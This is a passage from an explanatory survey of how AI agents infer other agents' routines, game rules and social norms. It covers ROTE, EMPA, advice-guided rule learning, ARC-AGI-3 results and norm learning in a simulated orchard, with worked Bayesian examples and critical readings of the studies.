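3. Run each program on the situations the person was in, and compare its output with what she did. The action that the program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. Multiply the prior by these probabilities to get the posterior.
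4. Let the programs vote on the next action, weighted by their posteriors.

The third step is the same calculation as in inverse planning, with programs in place of goals. Jha and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes the particle filter, and replace very poor programs with new ones. ROTE can also limit the vote to the best few programs, but accuracy was about the same with 1, 10 or all 30. The main experiments used all 30.

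The number ε allows for mistakes, much as β does in the Boltzmann rule, but it makes all mistakes equally likely. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person is more likely to take a slightly longer route than to walk away from her goal. A program doesn't assign values to actions, so both mistakes get the same probability.

### Two programs and three steps

Suppose someone moves around a grid and has six actions: left, right, up, down, stay, and pick up or drop a block. The language model has written two programs. The pacing program goes left until it reaches a wall, then right until it reaches another, and repeats. The fetching program goes to the green block, which is two squares to the left and three squares up. The pacing program is shorter and has a prior of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the fetching program. With ε = 0.1, the action a program predicts gets probability 0.9 and each of the other five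 gets 0.02.

The person steps left, left again, and then up. Both programs predicted the first two steps, so the probabilities remain at 0.8 and 0.2. At the third step, the pacing program predicted left and the fetching program predicted up. The weights are now

pacing: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.013

fetching: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.146

so the fetching program has a posterior of 0.146/0.159, or about 0.92. It predicts another step up, and the weighted vote gives that action a probability of 0.83. One informative step was enough to overturn a prior of four to one. Neither program needed to compute the value of any action.

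### The experiments

Most of the experiments took place in Construction, a grid world with walls and coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for simulated agents, mostly patrols such as following the outer wall clockwise. A few scripts used a search algorithm to find and carry blocks. ROTE took 20 steps of an agent's behaviour as input and predicted the agent's next action or next ten actions.

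Ten people acted out their own interpretation of each of the ten scripts without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched recordings and predicted what the player would do next. The researchers also used Partnr, a household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores such as tidying up toys. The task there was to predict which of 19 high-level tools an agent would use next.

They compared ROTE with three other methods. The first was behaviour cloning, which for the grid used a network similar to ToMnet, trained on about 900 recordings of the same ten scripts. The second asked a language model for the next action. The third, *AutoToM*, automates inverse planning by having a language model propose the goals and beliefs to consider. ROTE was significantly more accurate than all three in both settings. For each method that used a language model, the table gives the best result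 across the three models tested. It also gives the accuracy of random guessing.

| Task | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE clearly extracts something useful from 20 steps of behaviour. But these results are weak evidence that scripts predict better than planners, because the inverse-planning baseline did little or no better than guessing on any task. With two of the three language models it scored zero, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers. Jha and colleagues cite but did not test the limited-budget planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which did much better than guessing when tested on real people.

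The design of the human experiment also favours scripts, because participants were asked to follow them. The experiment shows that ROTE can recover a routine from a person's imperfect performance of it. It doesn't show how much of ordinary behaviour consists of such routines.

Jha and colleagues report that, on average, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as human observers did. The observers had seen three earlier recordings of the same player, while ROTE saw only the current one, which put ROTE at a disadvantage. ROTE did better than the observers on repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but the observers did much better when the player was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Inverse planning was designed for behaviour like moving the blocks.

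To check whether ROTE did well just by noticing repetition, the researchers measured how often each agent returned to an earlier position or repeated an action. The correlation with ROTE's accuracy was 0.06 for repeated actions and 0.30 for repeated positions. They call both extremely low, but 0.30 is large enough to suggest that repetition helped somewhat.

### New surroundings, and cost

A program such as "follow the wall" can keep working when the surroundings change, because it applies in any room. The researchers let ROTE watch a scripted agent for 20 steps, moved the agent to a different grid, and had ROTE predict its next ten actions. ROTE used the programs it already had, with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still more accurate than every other method tested. The researchers did not repeat this test with people, who might change their routine in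 a new place.

ROTE's first prediction is slower than behaviour cloning or a single language model query because ROTE must first write and check 30 programs. After that, each prediction only requires running some short programs, while the other methods based on language models generate new text at every step. Over many steps, ROTE was orders of magnitude faster than these methods, which matters for a robot that has to plan around someone for several minutes.

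The quality of the programs depends heavily on the language model. ROTE scored 52% on scripted agents with a 16-billion-parameter model specialised in code, but only 31% with a general model of the same size. In the household simulator, that general model scored at most 11% when it wrote programs and 33% when it named the next tool directly. All the models tested are small by current standards, so the method could probably score higher now.

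### When the script stops fitting

A script can predict what someone does without including the reason. Like a behaviour-cloned copy of the commuter, the script "walk west, go into A" has no instruction for a morning when café A is closed. The language model could add one, but "if A is closed, go to B" and "if A is closed, go home" fit her past mornings equally well, so the choice would depend on the language model's prior about people in general. An assistant meant to help her would have the same difficulty, because the script contains her route but not her goal of getting coffee.

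The posterior doesn't reveal this kind of failure either. Suppose the person on the grid had stayed still at the third step, which neither program predicted. Both weights would be multiplied by 0.02, and normalising would return the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. ROTE would still predict a step left with a probability of 0.72. An observer could notice the problem by tracking the weights before normalising, since both would have dropped sharply.

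ROTE can replace bad programs, but the standard for keeping one is very low. With the published settings, a program survives if it predicted at least one of 20 actions correctly. This removes programs that never worked, but it would not detect that a person had followed a routine for 15 steps and then abandoned it. Replacement improved early accuracy when there were few candidate programs and made less difference when there were many.

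Readable code also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one example, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's behaviour as random exploration. Castro et al. (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, use programs written with language models more ambitiously, as hypotheses about how learning works that scientists can test. Their programs predicted the choices of three species in a learning task better than the leading cognitive models did.

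Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions. They respond partly with a philosophical argument that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, then a program that captures someone's dispositions also captures her beliefs. They add that researchers still need to check whether the structure of the programs matches how people reason about each other's minds. The philosophical argument is not enough in practice, because the commuter's dispositions include what she would do if A were closed, and a program inferred from ordinary mornings doesn't contain that.

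They suggest that behaviour ranges from automatic to goal-directed, and that an observer should choose its method accordingly. They base this on tests in which they varied how strictly the programs had to follow the format of states and fixed rules. Strict enforcement did no significant harm with scripted agents, a moderate amount of structure worked best for people, and strict enforcement worked worst in the household simulator, where they think inverse planning might be more suitable.

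The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. For people, the three levels of strictness gave accuracies of 30%, 31% and 30%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. In the household simulator, strict rules lowered accuracy from 54% to 44% with the code model, but accuracy was higher with strict rules (51% against 44%) when a different language model wrote the programs. Jha and colleagues propose that an agent could learn to choose the right amount of structure for each task, but they have not built one. They also did not test what happens when someone drops a routine halfway through, which is when an observer would need to switch from scripts to goals.

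## Learning a new game from play and from a stranger's advice

A short program can describe a person's routine or the rules of a world. In the maze and food-truck experiments, the observer knew how the world worked and had to infer what the walker wanted. Someone starting an unfamiliar video game knows that she wants to win, but she doesn't know what the coloured squares on the screen do, or even what counts as winning. She can find out by trying things or by asking someone who has played.

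Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that infers the rules of a game from its own play and one written message from an earlier player. The agent needs a human model to interpret the message, because it has to infer what the writer knew from what they wrote.

### A world model made of game rules

The agent builds on *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021). They use the term *theory-based reinforcement learning* for model-based reinforcement learning in which the world model is a readable program of rules, similar to the rules people seem to use when they think about objects and agents.

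The agent EMPA writes a game's rules in the Video Game Description Language, a small programming language for Atari-style games. A program specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. For example, a program might specify that yellow squares chase the player and kill her on contact, and that she wins when no green squares are left. EMPA can run the program to see where a series of moves would lead. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 10³⁷ possible programs.

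EMPA compares programs by Bayes' rule and gives them all the same prior. It assumes that two kinds of object always affect each other in the same way, so a single collision reveals most of what there is to know about that pair. The agent therefore explores by looking for pairs it hasn't yet seen touch and planning a route that will bring them together, even if it must first fetch a key or cross a busy road. When it plans to win, it gives itself credit for partial progress, such as picking up one of several diamonds or getting closer to the next.

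Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object appeared as a plain coloured block. They measured learning efficiency, which combines how many levels a player completes with how quickly they complete them. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 games. In 67 games, Double DQN, a standard model-free network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves, EMPA failed badly in games that need a long sequence of steps before any reward appears.

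The network started with no knowledge of games, whereas EMPA was built with knowledge of the kinds of rules a game can have. EMPA also received a list of objects and positions instead of an image, and the researchers specified which object was the player and which were walls. The comparison therefore measures how much this prior knowledge helps, and Tsividis and colleagues present it that way. They also point out that people learn games even faster after watching an expert or reading instructions, but EMPA could not learn from either.

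### Advice as a second kind of evidence

Colas and colleagues add the message to Bayes' rule:

P(T|E,L) ∝ P(E|T) P(L|T) P(T)

T is a theory, meaning one candidate program of rules. E is everything the agent has experienced in the game, and L is the message.

The prior, P(T), favours simple games, since each extra rule makes a theory less probable at the start. It gives any two kinds of object a 25% chance of affecting each other, and each kind a 10% chance of mattering to a win or loss condition when its members die.

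To calculate P(E|T), the agent breaks its experience into small events. For each candidate theory, it simulates the game 20 times from just before an event, repeating its own action, and counts how often the event follows. Suppose a yellow square moves one step left. This happens in all 20 simulations under a theory where yellow always moves left, but in only about five under a theory where yellow moves in a random direction. One step left favours the first theory by 4 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 64 to 1.

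P(L|T) is the probability that someone who believed T would write this message. The agent estimates it by giving a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, a description of the rules in T, asking for advice to a new player, and reading off the probability of the earlier player's exact words. This is Bayesian theory of mind applied to a written message instead of a walk. Colas and colleagues don't claim that the language model accurately predicts how people write. The agent only compares theories, so if the model underestimates the probability of an odd phrase by the same factor under every theory, the error cancels.

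The agent can't check every possible theory because there are far too many, so it tracks 20 of them with a particle filter. Every 20 time steps, it updates this set and tries changing one rule at a time in each theory. It does much more of this after it dies or sees a new kind of object. The language model also helps choose which changes to try by answering multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens to the player when she touches yellow.

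The message therefore enters the calculation twice, once to suggest rules and once to score them. The published test for accepting a change uses only the posterior probabilities of the old and new theories. It doesn't correct for the suggestions' bias towards the message, so advice may count for more than it should under the formula.

### One update on "avoid yellow"

Two theories might differ only in the rule for what happens when yellow touches the player. In the deadly theory the player dies, and in the harmless theory nothing happens. The prior gives "nothing happens" a probability of 0.75 and divides the other 0.25 equally among nine kinds of interaction, so killing gets about 0.028. Before any evidence, the odds are therefore 27 to 1 in favor of the harmless theory over the deadly one.

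The agent now receives the message "avoid yellow". A player who knew that yellow kills would be much more likely to write this than one who didn't. Suppose the language model gives the message 100 times as high a probability under the deadly theory as under the other theory (an invented figure). The odds become 100 to 27 in favour of the deadly theory, a probability of 0.79. If these were the only two theories, about 16 of the agent's 20 hypotheses would now contain the rule that yellow kills, although the agent has never touched a yellow square.

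The message also changes what the agent does next. Its possible goals are collisions that it can bring about, and each has a value in two parts. One part is for usefulness, from 10 for a collision that helps to win down to 0. The other is for information:

information value = 1 − (hypotheses that make the most common prediction / all hypotheses)

If the 20 hypotheses were evenly split over yellow, touching it would have an information value of 0.5. After the message, the value is 1 − 16/20 = 0.2. The agent picks goals with probability proportional to their total value, so it is now less likely to investigate yellow.

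Even if the agent picks yellow as its goal, it probably won't touch it. The agent plans ten steps ahead using only its most probable theory. A plan earns at most 1 point for progress towards the chosen goal and loses 100 if the theory predicts that the player will lose. Once the most probable theory is that yellow is deadly, every plan that ends in a collision with yellow gets a very low score.

### If the adviser was wrong

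If yellow is in fact harmless, one touch would be enough for Bayes' rule to correct the agent's belief that it is deadly, because the player would survive in all 20 simulations of the harmless theory and in none of the simulations of the deadly theory. But the agent avoids yellow, so it never collects that evidence.

Something close to this happened in *avoidGeorge*, a game in which the player protects allies from an enemy. One message wrongly warned that green squares were dangerous. The person and the program that received it never touched green in their first three attempts, while other players touched it five times on average. This is only one message, but the result is what we would expect from the design.

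In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, Colas and colleagues describe the simplification behind this. Strictly, the agent should infer the adviser's beliefs from the message, the adviser's experience from those beliefs, and the rules from that experience. They skip most of this by assuming that the adviser's beliefs are correct, so the agent can't account for honest mistakes. Yet 11% of the human messages contained an error, and the instructions warned human participants that the advice might be wrong.

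The agent could instead allow a 5% chance that the adviser has the rule about yellow backwards. "Avoid yellow" would then be only 16 times as probable under the deadly theory, instead of 100 times, and the probability that yellow kills would drop from 0.79 to 0.37. The harmless theory would again be more probable, and the agent could touch yellow to find out. If the warning was true, however, it would lose a life. A sensible level of trust depends on how reliable the adviser is and how harmful a mistake would be. The agent estimates neither, and Colas and colleagues leave judging an adviser's reliability to future work.

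### People and programs with and without advice

The experiment used ten games with four levels each. Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people online and kept 120, excluding two who completed no levels in at least three games. They divided the participants into three groups of 40. One group had no advice, another read messages from earlier human players, and the third read messages from the program. Each person played five games, so each game had about 20 players per group. The researchers ran the program 20 times per condition to match.

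Players almost certainly had 15 lives per game, the number given in both the description of the method and the instructions participants read. An overview figure in the paper shows ten lives instead. The results also use a ten-life limit, counting how much players achieved within their first ten lives.

Without advice, the median participant solved nine of the ten games within that limit, and the program solved all ten. Different games were hard for people and for the program. In *avoidGeorge*, which needs quick and accurate planning, the program typically completed all four levels and people completed none. In *relational*, players have to discover which objects combine to make new ones. A quarter of the participants tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the program, but 40% completed fewer than two levels.

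Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. The table shows how much each kind of advice improved a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that combines levels completed with speed of learning.

| Learner | Advice from a person | Advice from the program |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Program | +0.04 | +0.09 |

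All four gains are statistically significant. The program's advice helped people, but the difference between the two kinds of advice isn't significant for them, so we can't conclude from this experiment whether the program's advice was better. The program writes advice by giving its most probable theory to the language model and asking for a message. These messages tend to be thorough lists of what kills what.

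The program learned significantly more from these lists than from human messages. To check whether the lists contained better knowledge, the researchers had the program write advice based on recordings of human play. It still learned more from this advice than from people's own messages, which suggests that style matters. One person wrote that orange was "like terminator", and others recommended taking time to look for safe patterns. Human readers can use such remarks, but the program's theories cannot represent them.

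But the program has an advantage when the advice comes from the same language model it uses to estimate how probable that advice is, because its assumption about the adviser is then exactly right. Messages from people are a much better test of learning from strangers, and with them the gain was only 0.04. The gain may have been small partly because the program already learned quickly without help and had less room to improve.

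Advice helped most where a rule was hard to guess but easy to state. In four of the games, players who read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. In *relational*, players who read about making tools discovered the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. In games that depend on quick reactions, advice helped people little, and they still had to practise.

Messages that helped people also tended to help the program, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.24. Colas and colleagues think this suggests that people and the program combine language and experience in similar ways. The correlations are too weak to support this conclusion strongly, and some messages contain more information, which would help almost any reader.

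### Ten players with two lives each

Colas and colleagues also tested whether knowledge could build up across players when none had time to learn a whole game. They arranged copies of the program in chains of ten, as earlier experiments had done with human players. Each copy played two lives, then wrote a message for the next copy.

Later copies did better than the first in eight of the ten games, by 0.44 to 0.57 on the same 0-to-1 score. The first copy had already mastered the other two. The second copy was close to mastery in some games, while progress was more gradual in others.

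Performance sometimes got worse in two games. In *relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible, so even a player who knows the rules may use up both lives. *PlaqueAttack* can be won either by destroying the attackers or by repairing what they damage. A message usually described only one of these strategies, which gave its reader less reason to try the other. Since each copy heard from just one predecessor, omissions could pass down the chain as easily as discoveries. The researchers suggest learning from several teachers, or choosing among them.

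### Whether the rules have to be built in

Colas and colleagues also tested two agents without explicit theories. Double DQN completed no levels within ten lives. An agent that used LLaMA-3.1-70B directly, with step-by-step reasoning and a scratchpad for notes, never completed more than one level of any game and usually completed none. The researchers attribute the difference to the value of structured theories.

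Language models have since become far better at unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The test used the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to connect every company's models to the games. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the same conditions, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

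Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. A poor score can therefore reflect how little an agent could remember. Memory may also have limited the LLaMA agent, which could see its recent moves but had to fit everything else it had learned into 400 words.

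The LLaMA result is therefore no longer good evidence that a language model needs a hand-built language of rules to learn a new game. But ARC-AGI-3 is not a direct repeat of the experiment, because its games are deterministic and wait for the player to move, while several of Colas and colleagues' games have random movement or require fast reactions.

Astra wrote its own explicit world models, so its success also doesn't show that such models are unnecessary. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact, code-like shorthand. In a separate set-up where it could run code, Astra wrote models of the games, as well as programs that searched for plans. For one maze game, it also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize did not test how well Astra would do if it couldn't write any of this down, so we don't know how much of its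 score depends on doing so.

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues thought that systems with less built-in structure might match EMPA, but suspected that any successful system would benefit from learning a model and planning with it as separate tasks. Astra's notes and code fit that prediction fairly well. The case for having researchers supply the language in which the rules are written now looks weaker. Colas and colleagues wrote their games in the same language that their agent uses for its theories, so the true rules were always among those it could consider. If a game had a kind of rule that the language couldn't express, the agent would settle on whichever wrong theory fit best.

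Their approach still has practical advantages. It takes between an hour and a day on a single graphics processor, depending on the game, while Astra cost about $26,000 to reach 62.7% on the whole set of games. It also keeps 20 competing theories, so a researcher can see how uncertain the agent is about yellow squares and how much one message from a stranger has changed its beliefs.

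## Learning a community's rules by watching its members

Touching a deadly square in a video game kills the player whether or not anyone has warned her, but breaking a community's rule may have no such effect. A visitor who picks apples from a neighbour's tree gets the apples. If there is no sign by the tree and nobody to ask, she can learn that she shouldn't take them only by noticing what other people do when they walk past.

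In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that learn this way. Several agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river, and a newcomer has to infer which rules they follow. Using Bayes' rule to identify norms is an older idea, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) traces to Cranefield and colleagues.

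### Wanting to and having to

One person who forgoes something may be following her own taste, but many people who forgo it are probably following a rule. Suppose that, without a rule, one person in five would always leave a ripe apple because they dislike apples, and everyone else would take it. With a rule against picking apples, each person leaves it 95% of the time. If an observer sees one woman pass the tree four times without picking anything, the odds that there is a rule increase only about fourfold, because a woman who dislikes apples would pass every time. If four different people each pass once without picking anything, the odds increase about 500-fold, because four people are very unlikely to all dislike apples.

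In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether ordinary people separate norms from desires when they explain behaviour. They showed two short illustrated stories to 200 Americans online. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, although there is a tray-return station. Casey, who has been watching, may ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the other story, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and an onlooker may ask Avery to pick it up.

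For each story, some groups of participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely someone would be to return a tray if the norm existed but she didn't want to. About 50 other participants judged how likely the norm was after seeing what Bailey or Avery did. The model predicted these judgments from the other groups' estimates. Participants thought the norm was less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again if the onlooker objected.

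Tan and Ong compared five versions of the model that differ in how norms affect people. The table shows each version's correlation with participants' judgements.

| Assumption | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both what people want and, directly, what they do | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Norms affect what people do, but not what they want | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Norms affect what people do only by changing what they want | 0.98 | 0.83 |
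| People have wants but there are no norms | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| There are norms but people have no wants | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The litter story favours the version in the top row, which Tan and Ong prefer, but in the tray story a model without norms did just as well. Tan and Ong rely partly on other answers from the same experiment, in which participants thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, and also more likely to return it whatever Bailey wanted.

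Familiar norms made the test less sensitive. Many participants were already certain the norm existed before anyone acted, so they had little room to become more confident. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where people have no idea what the norms might be. The orchard is such a setting, although its inhabitants are programs.

### The orchard and its rules

Oldenburg and Tan adapted their orchard from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of test environments for groups of agents. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory but doesn't affect what agents can do there. Each agent has one of three visibly different roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

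Several agents acting in a shared environment, each with its own reward function, make up a *Markov game*. A *norm-augmented Markov game* adds three things. There is a set of possible norms, each of which is a function that looks at an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Every agent has a prior over which norms the whole group follows. And every agent pays a private cost for violating a norm, in proportion to how strongly it believes in that norm. Written norm by norm, the agent's new reward is

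R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

Here R is the ordinary reward, P(ν) is the agent's belief in norm ν, C(ν) is the cost of violating ν, and ν(h) is 1 if history h violates ν. If an apple is worth 1, a violation costs 1, and the agent is 97% sure the apple is forbidden, taking it is worth 1 − 0.97 = 0.03.

Norms come in two forms. A *prohibition* forbids actions that have a certain effect, such as moving onto a square that contains an apple and belongs to someone else. An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps.

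### Planning to keep the rules

A prohibition is easy to include in a plan, because the planner can check each step separately and subtract a penalty for any violation. An obligation is harder because it may take many steps to fulfil. Oldenburg and Tan therefore give their agents two planning modes.

An agent normally uses *reward-oriented planning*, in which it looks for apples while respecting prohibitions and ignoring obligations. When an obligation is triggered, the agent switches to *obligation-oriented planning*. It then receives a reward of 1 for reaching the obligation's goal, and looks for an efficient route there that breaks no prohibitions. If several obligations are waiting, it handles them in the order they arose, then goes back to collecting apples. This saves a lot of computation, but the agent can't prepare for an obligation before it is triggered. For example, a cleaner may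 wander to the far end of the orchard when the river is 29% dirty, because it doesn't take into account that it will soon have to walk back.

An agent that is unsure of the norms has two ways to decide which to follow. With *thresholding*, it obeys only the norms it considers at least 95% probable. With *sampling*, it draws a random set of norms, including each with the probability it currently assigns to that norm, and obeys this set for 10 or 15 steps before drawing again. Agents that use sampling therefore sometimes follow norms they are unsure of.

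### Updating one rule at a time

To learn the norms, an agent assumes that its neighbours plan the same way it does, are Boltzmann-rational, and already know the norms. The last assumption is often false, since a neighbour may be a newcomer too, but it means the agent doesn't have to infer what its neighbours believe about the norms.

The list of candidates contains 68 norms, and any combination of them might be in force. That makes 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms, or about 3 × 10²⁰, far too many to compare. Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a *mean-field approximation*, which here means that the agent updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one that could be in force:

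P(ν | action) ∝ P(action | ν) P(ν)

In an example with invented likelihoods, a newcomer gives the rule "don't take apples from other people's land" a prior of 0.05, which is also the figure in the experiments. If the rule holds, a neighbour leaves a tempting apple alone with probability 0.95, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.5. Each apple left alone then multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After five such observations the newcomer's belief is 0.57. After ten, the odds are

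(0.05/0.95) × 1.9¹⁰ = 32

which is a probability of 0.97. The tenth observation is the one that takes it past the 95% threshold, so from then on the newcomer leaves those apples alone too.

Then someone takes an apple. The probability of this was 0.05 if the rule holds and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the odds in favor of the rule fall by a factor of ten and the newcomer's belief in it drops to 0.76. The newcomer stops obeying the rule, and would start again only after seeing three more apples left alone.

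The real likelihoods come from planning, and they depend heavily on how large a penalty the observer thinks a violation carries. If a neighbour chooses between an apple worth 1 and a step worth nothing, with β = 1 and no rule, the Boltzmann formula gives a probability of 0.27 that he leaves the apple. A rule that adds a penalty of 1 for taking it raises that probability to 0.50. Each apple left alone still multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.9, but a theft now multiplies them by only 0.68, because the observer expects thefts half the time even if the rule exists. After ten apples left alone and one theft, the observer's belief in the rule would be 0.95 instead of 0.76.

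### What the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, three experienced agents, one in each role, were certain of five norms and followed them. Two of these norms were prohibitions, which protected other agents' apples and patches with few apples left. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. A single learner in the egalitarian role started with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 candidate norms. Each condition had 13 runs of 300 steps.

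The learner acquired most of the five norms within the 300 steps, although it could see some of them in action only occasionally. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay, to which it assigned an average probability of only about 0.4 at the end. To pay, a farmer had to chase a cleaner who was moving around the orchard, and often failed to catch up. The learner does not account for failed attempts, so it treated each one as evidence that the duty did not exist.

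The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. In the table, recall is the share of real norms that the learner accepted (with a belief of at least 0.95), and precision is the share of accepted norms that were real.

| Share of the run completed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

These averages imply that the learner finished with about 13 rules, only about four of them real. This got worse over time because the learner accepted false rules faster than real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final recall was 0.57 and precision 0.06, which implies about nine false rules. There were roughly as many with five norms, so much of the problem seems to come from the orchard itself and how the learner interprets it.

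Oldenburg and Tan looked through the runs and found two causes. They call one "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so no one ever walked around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that walking around at such times was forbidden. If the river did get that dirty, an agent with this belief would have a reason to stand still when someone needed to go and clean it.

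The other cause was overlap between the candidate rules. The list contains seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60%, and a cleaner who starts work at 30% satisfies all of them. An observer that weighed the rules together would have no reason to believe the others, because the 30% rule already accounts for everything the cleaner does. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. An observer that updates each rule separately can't do it, so the same behaviour counts as evidence for several versions. These duplicates lower the learner's precision but are less serious than a mistaken rule against walking. They do little harm in practice, since an agent that cleans at 30% also keeps the 40% rule.

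Following the five norms benefited the group. When the experienced agents followed them, total reward kept rising through the run and few apple patches dried up. Without the norms, patches dried up quickly. Cleaning the river seems to have mattered most. The ban on picking from sparse patches had little effect, possibly because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

### From one generation to the next

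A community's norms last only if newcomers learn them before the old members leave. The next experiment had six agents, two in each role, with staggered ages and a fixed lifespan. When an agent died, a "child" who knew none of the norms replaced it in the same role. Three of the original six agents were experienced, and each simulation ran for about three generations.

The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone, so a child could learn from five others, each of whom showed compliance every time they passed an apple. Obligations did much worse and did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps. This surprised Oldenburg and Tan, because the lone learner had needed only 300 steps to learn most of the obligations.

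One reason is that agents can learn a cleaner's duty only by watching cleaners, and a child in that role had just one other cleaner to watch. The other reason is probably that agents in this experiment drew a new set of norms every ten steps, and an agent halfway to the river would turn back if its new set did not include the duty to clean. An agent that is 70% sure of the duty and needs 20 steps to carry it out has to draw the duty twice in a row, which happens only 49% of the time. When it fails, its neighbours see a cleaner who doesn't clean, become less sure of the duty, and drop it more often. Eventually the whole group forgot all the obligations it had started with.

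The agents in the orchard couldn't talk to one another, and an experiment with people suggests that this matters. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,348 participants each learned one of three fairly complicated procedures for choosing spaces in a virtual car park, and were then paired up. When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't discuss it, the procedures often got simpler or disappeared. One chance to talk, halfway through the task, was enough to preserve them well. The simplified versions also tended to be less fair, because one partner always got the better space. The comparison with the orchard is loose, because these procedures coordinate two people and aren't duties like cleaning a river. But a child in the orchard who could ask the older cleaner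 what she was doing by the river would presumably have learned the duty much sooner.

### Rules that serve no purpose

Oldenburg and Tan also left three learners in the orchard with no experienced agents. Within 300 steps, the learners had settled on a shared set of norms without punishment or discussion. With 68 candidate rules and a prior of 0.05 for each, an agent begins by obeying about three rules drawn at random. A neighbour who sees it obey one of them becomes a little more confident in that rule and more likely to obey it too, so a rule first obeyed by chance can become shared.

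Many of the norms that emerged were useless. For example, "If you are facing east, don't move" seems to have taken hold in six of the 13 runs. (The published table gives its frequency as 0.46%, which is impossible with 13 runs, so the figure is probably a proportion.) The learners had no reason to prefer useful rules, because each was penalized for breaking any rule it believed in, whether or not the rule helped the group. Oldenburg and Tan expect better norms to emerge among agents that think strategically about which rules to follow.

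In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule of this kind a *silly rule*, meaning that nobody else gains anything directly when one person follows it. People who live by such rules rarely find them silly. Among the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine hunting trips and used nine of the arrows. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the village. A robot that learned to make arrows by copying only the steps that help them fly would break several of the Awá's rules.

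Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can help a group by letting members see whether others still enforce the rules. In their simulations, groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden coped better with a false rumour that few people were willing to punish violations, and broke up sooner when few people actually were. When each interaction was more burdensome, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. The rule about facing east can't help in this way in the orchard, where nobody punishes anyone, so it only stops agents from walking east.

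### Learning from punishment

Other researchers have used sanctions to teach norms by trial and error. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) placed eight agents in a world with several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps, so it was very hard for an agent to work out which berry had caused it. In some versions of the world, the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw anyone who ate it change colour. An agent that punished the eater earned 15 points, and the eater lost 35.

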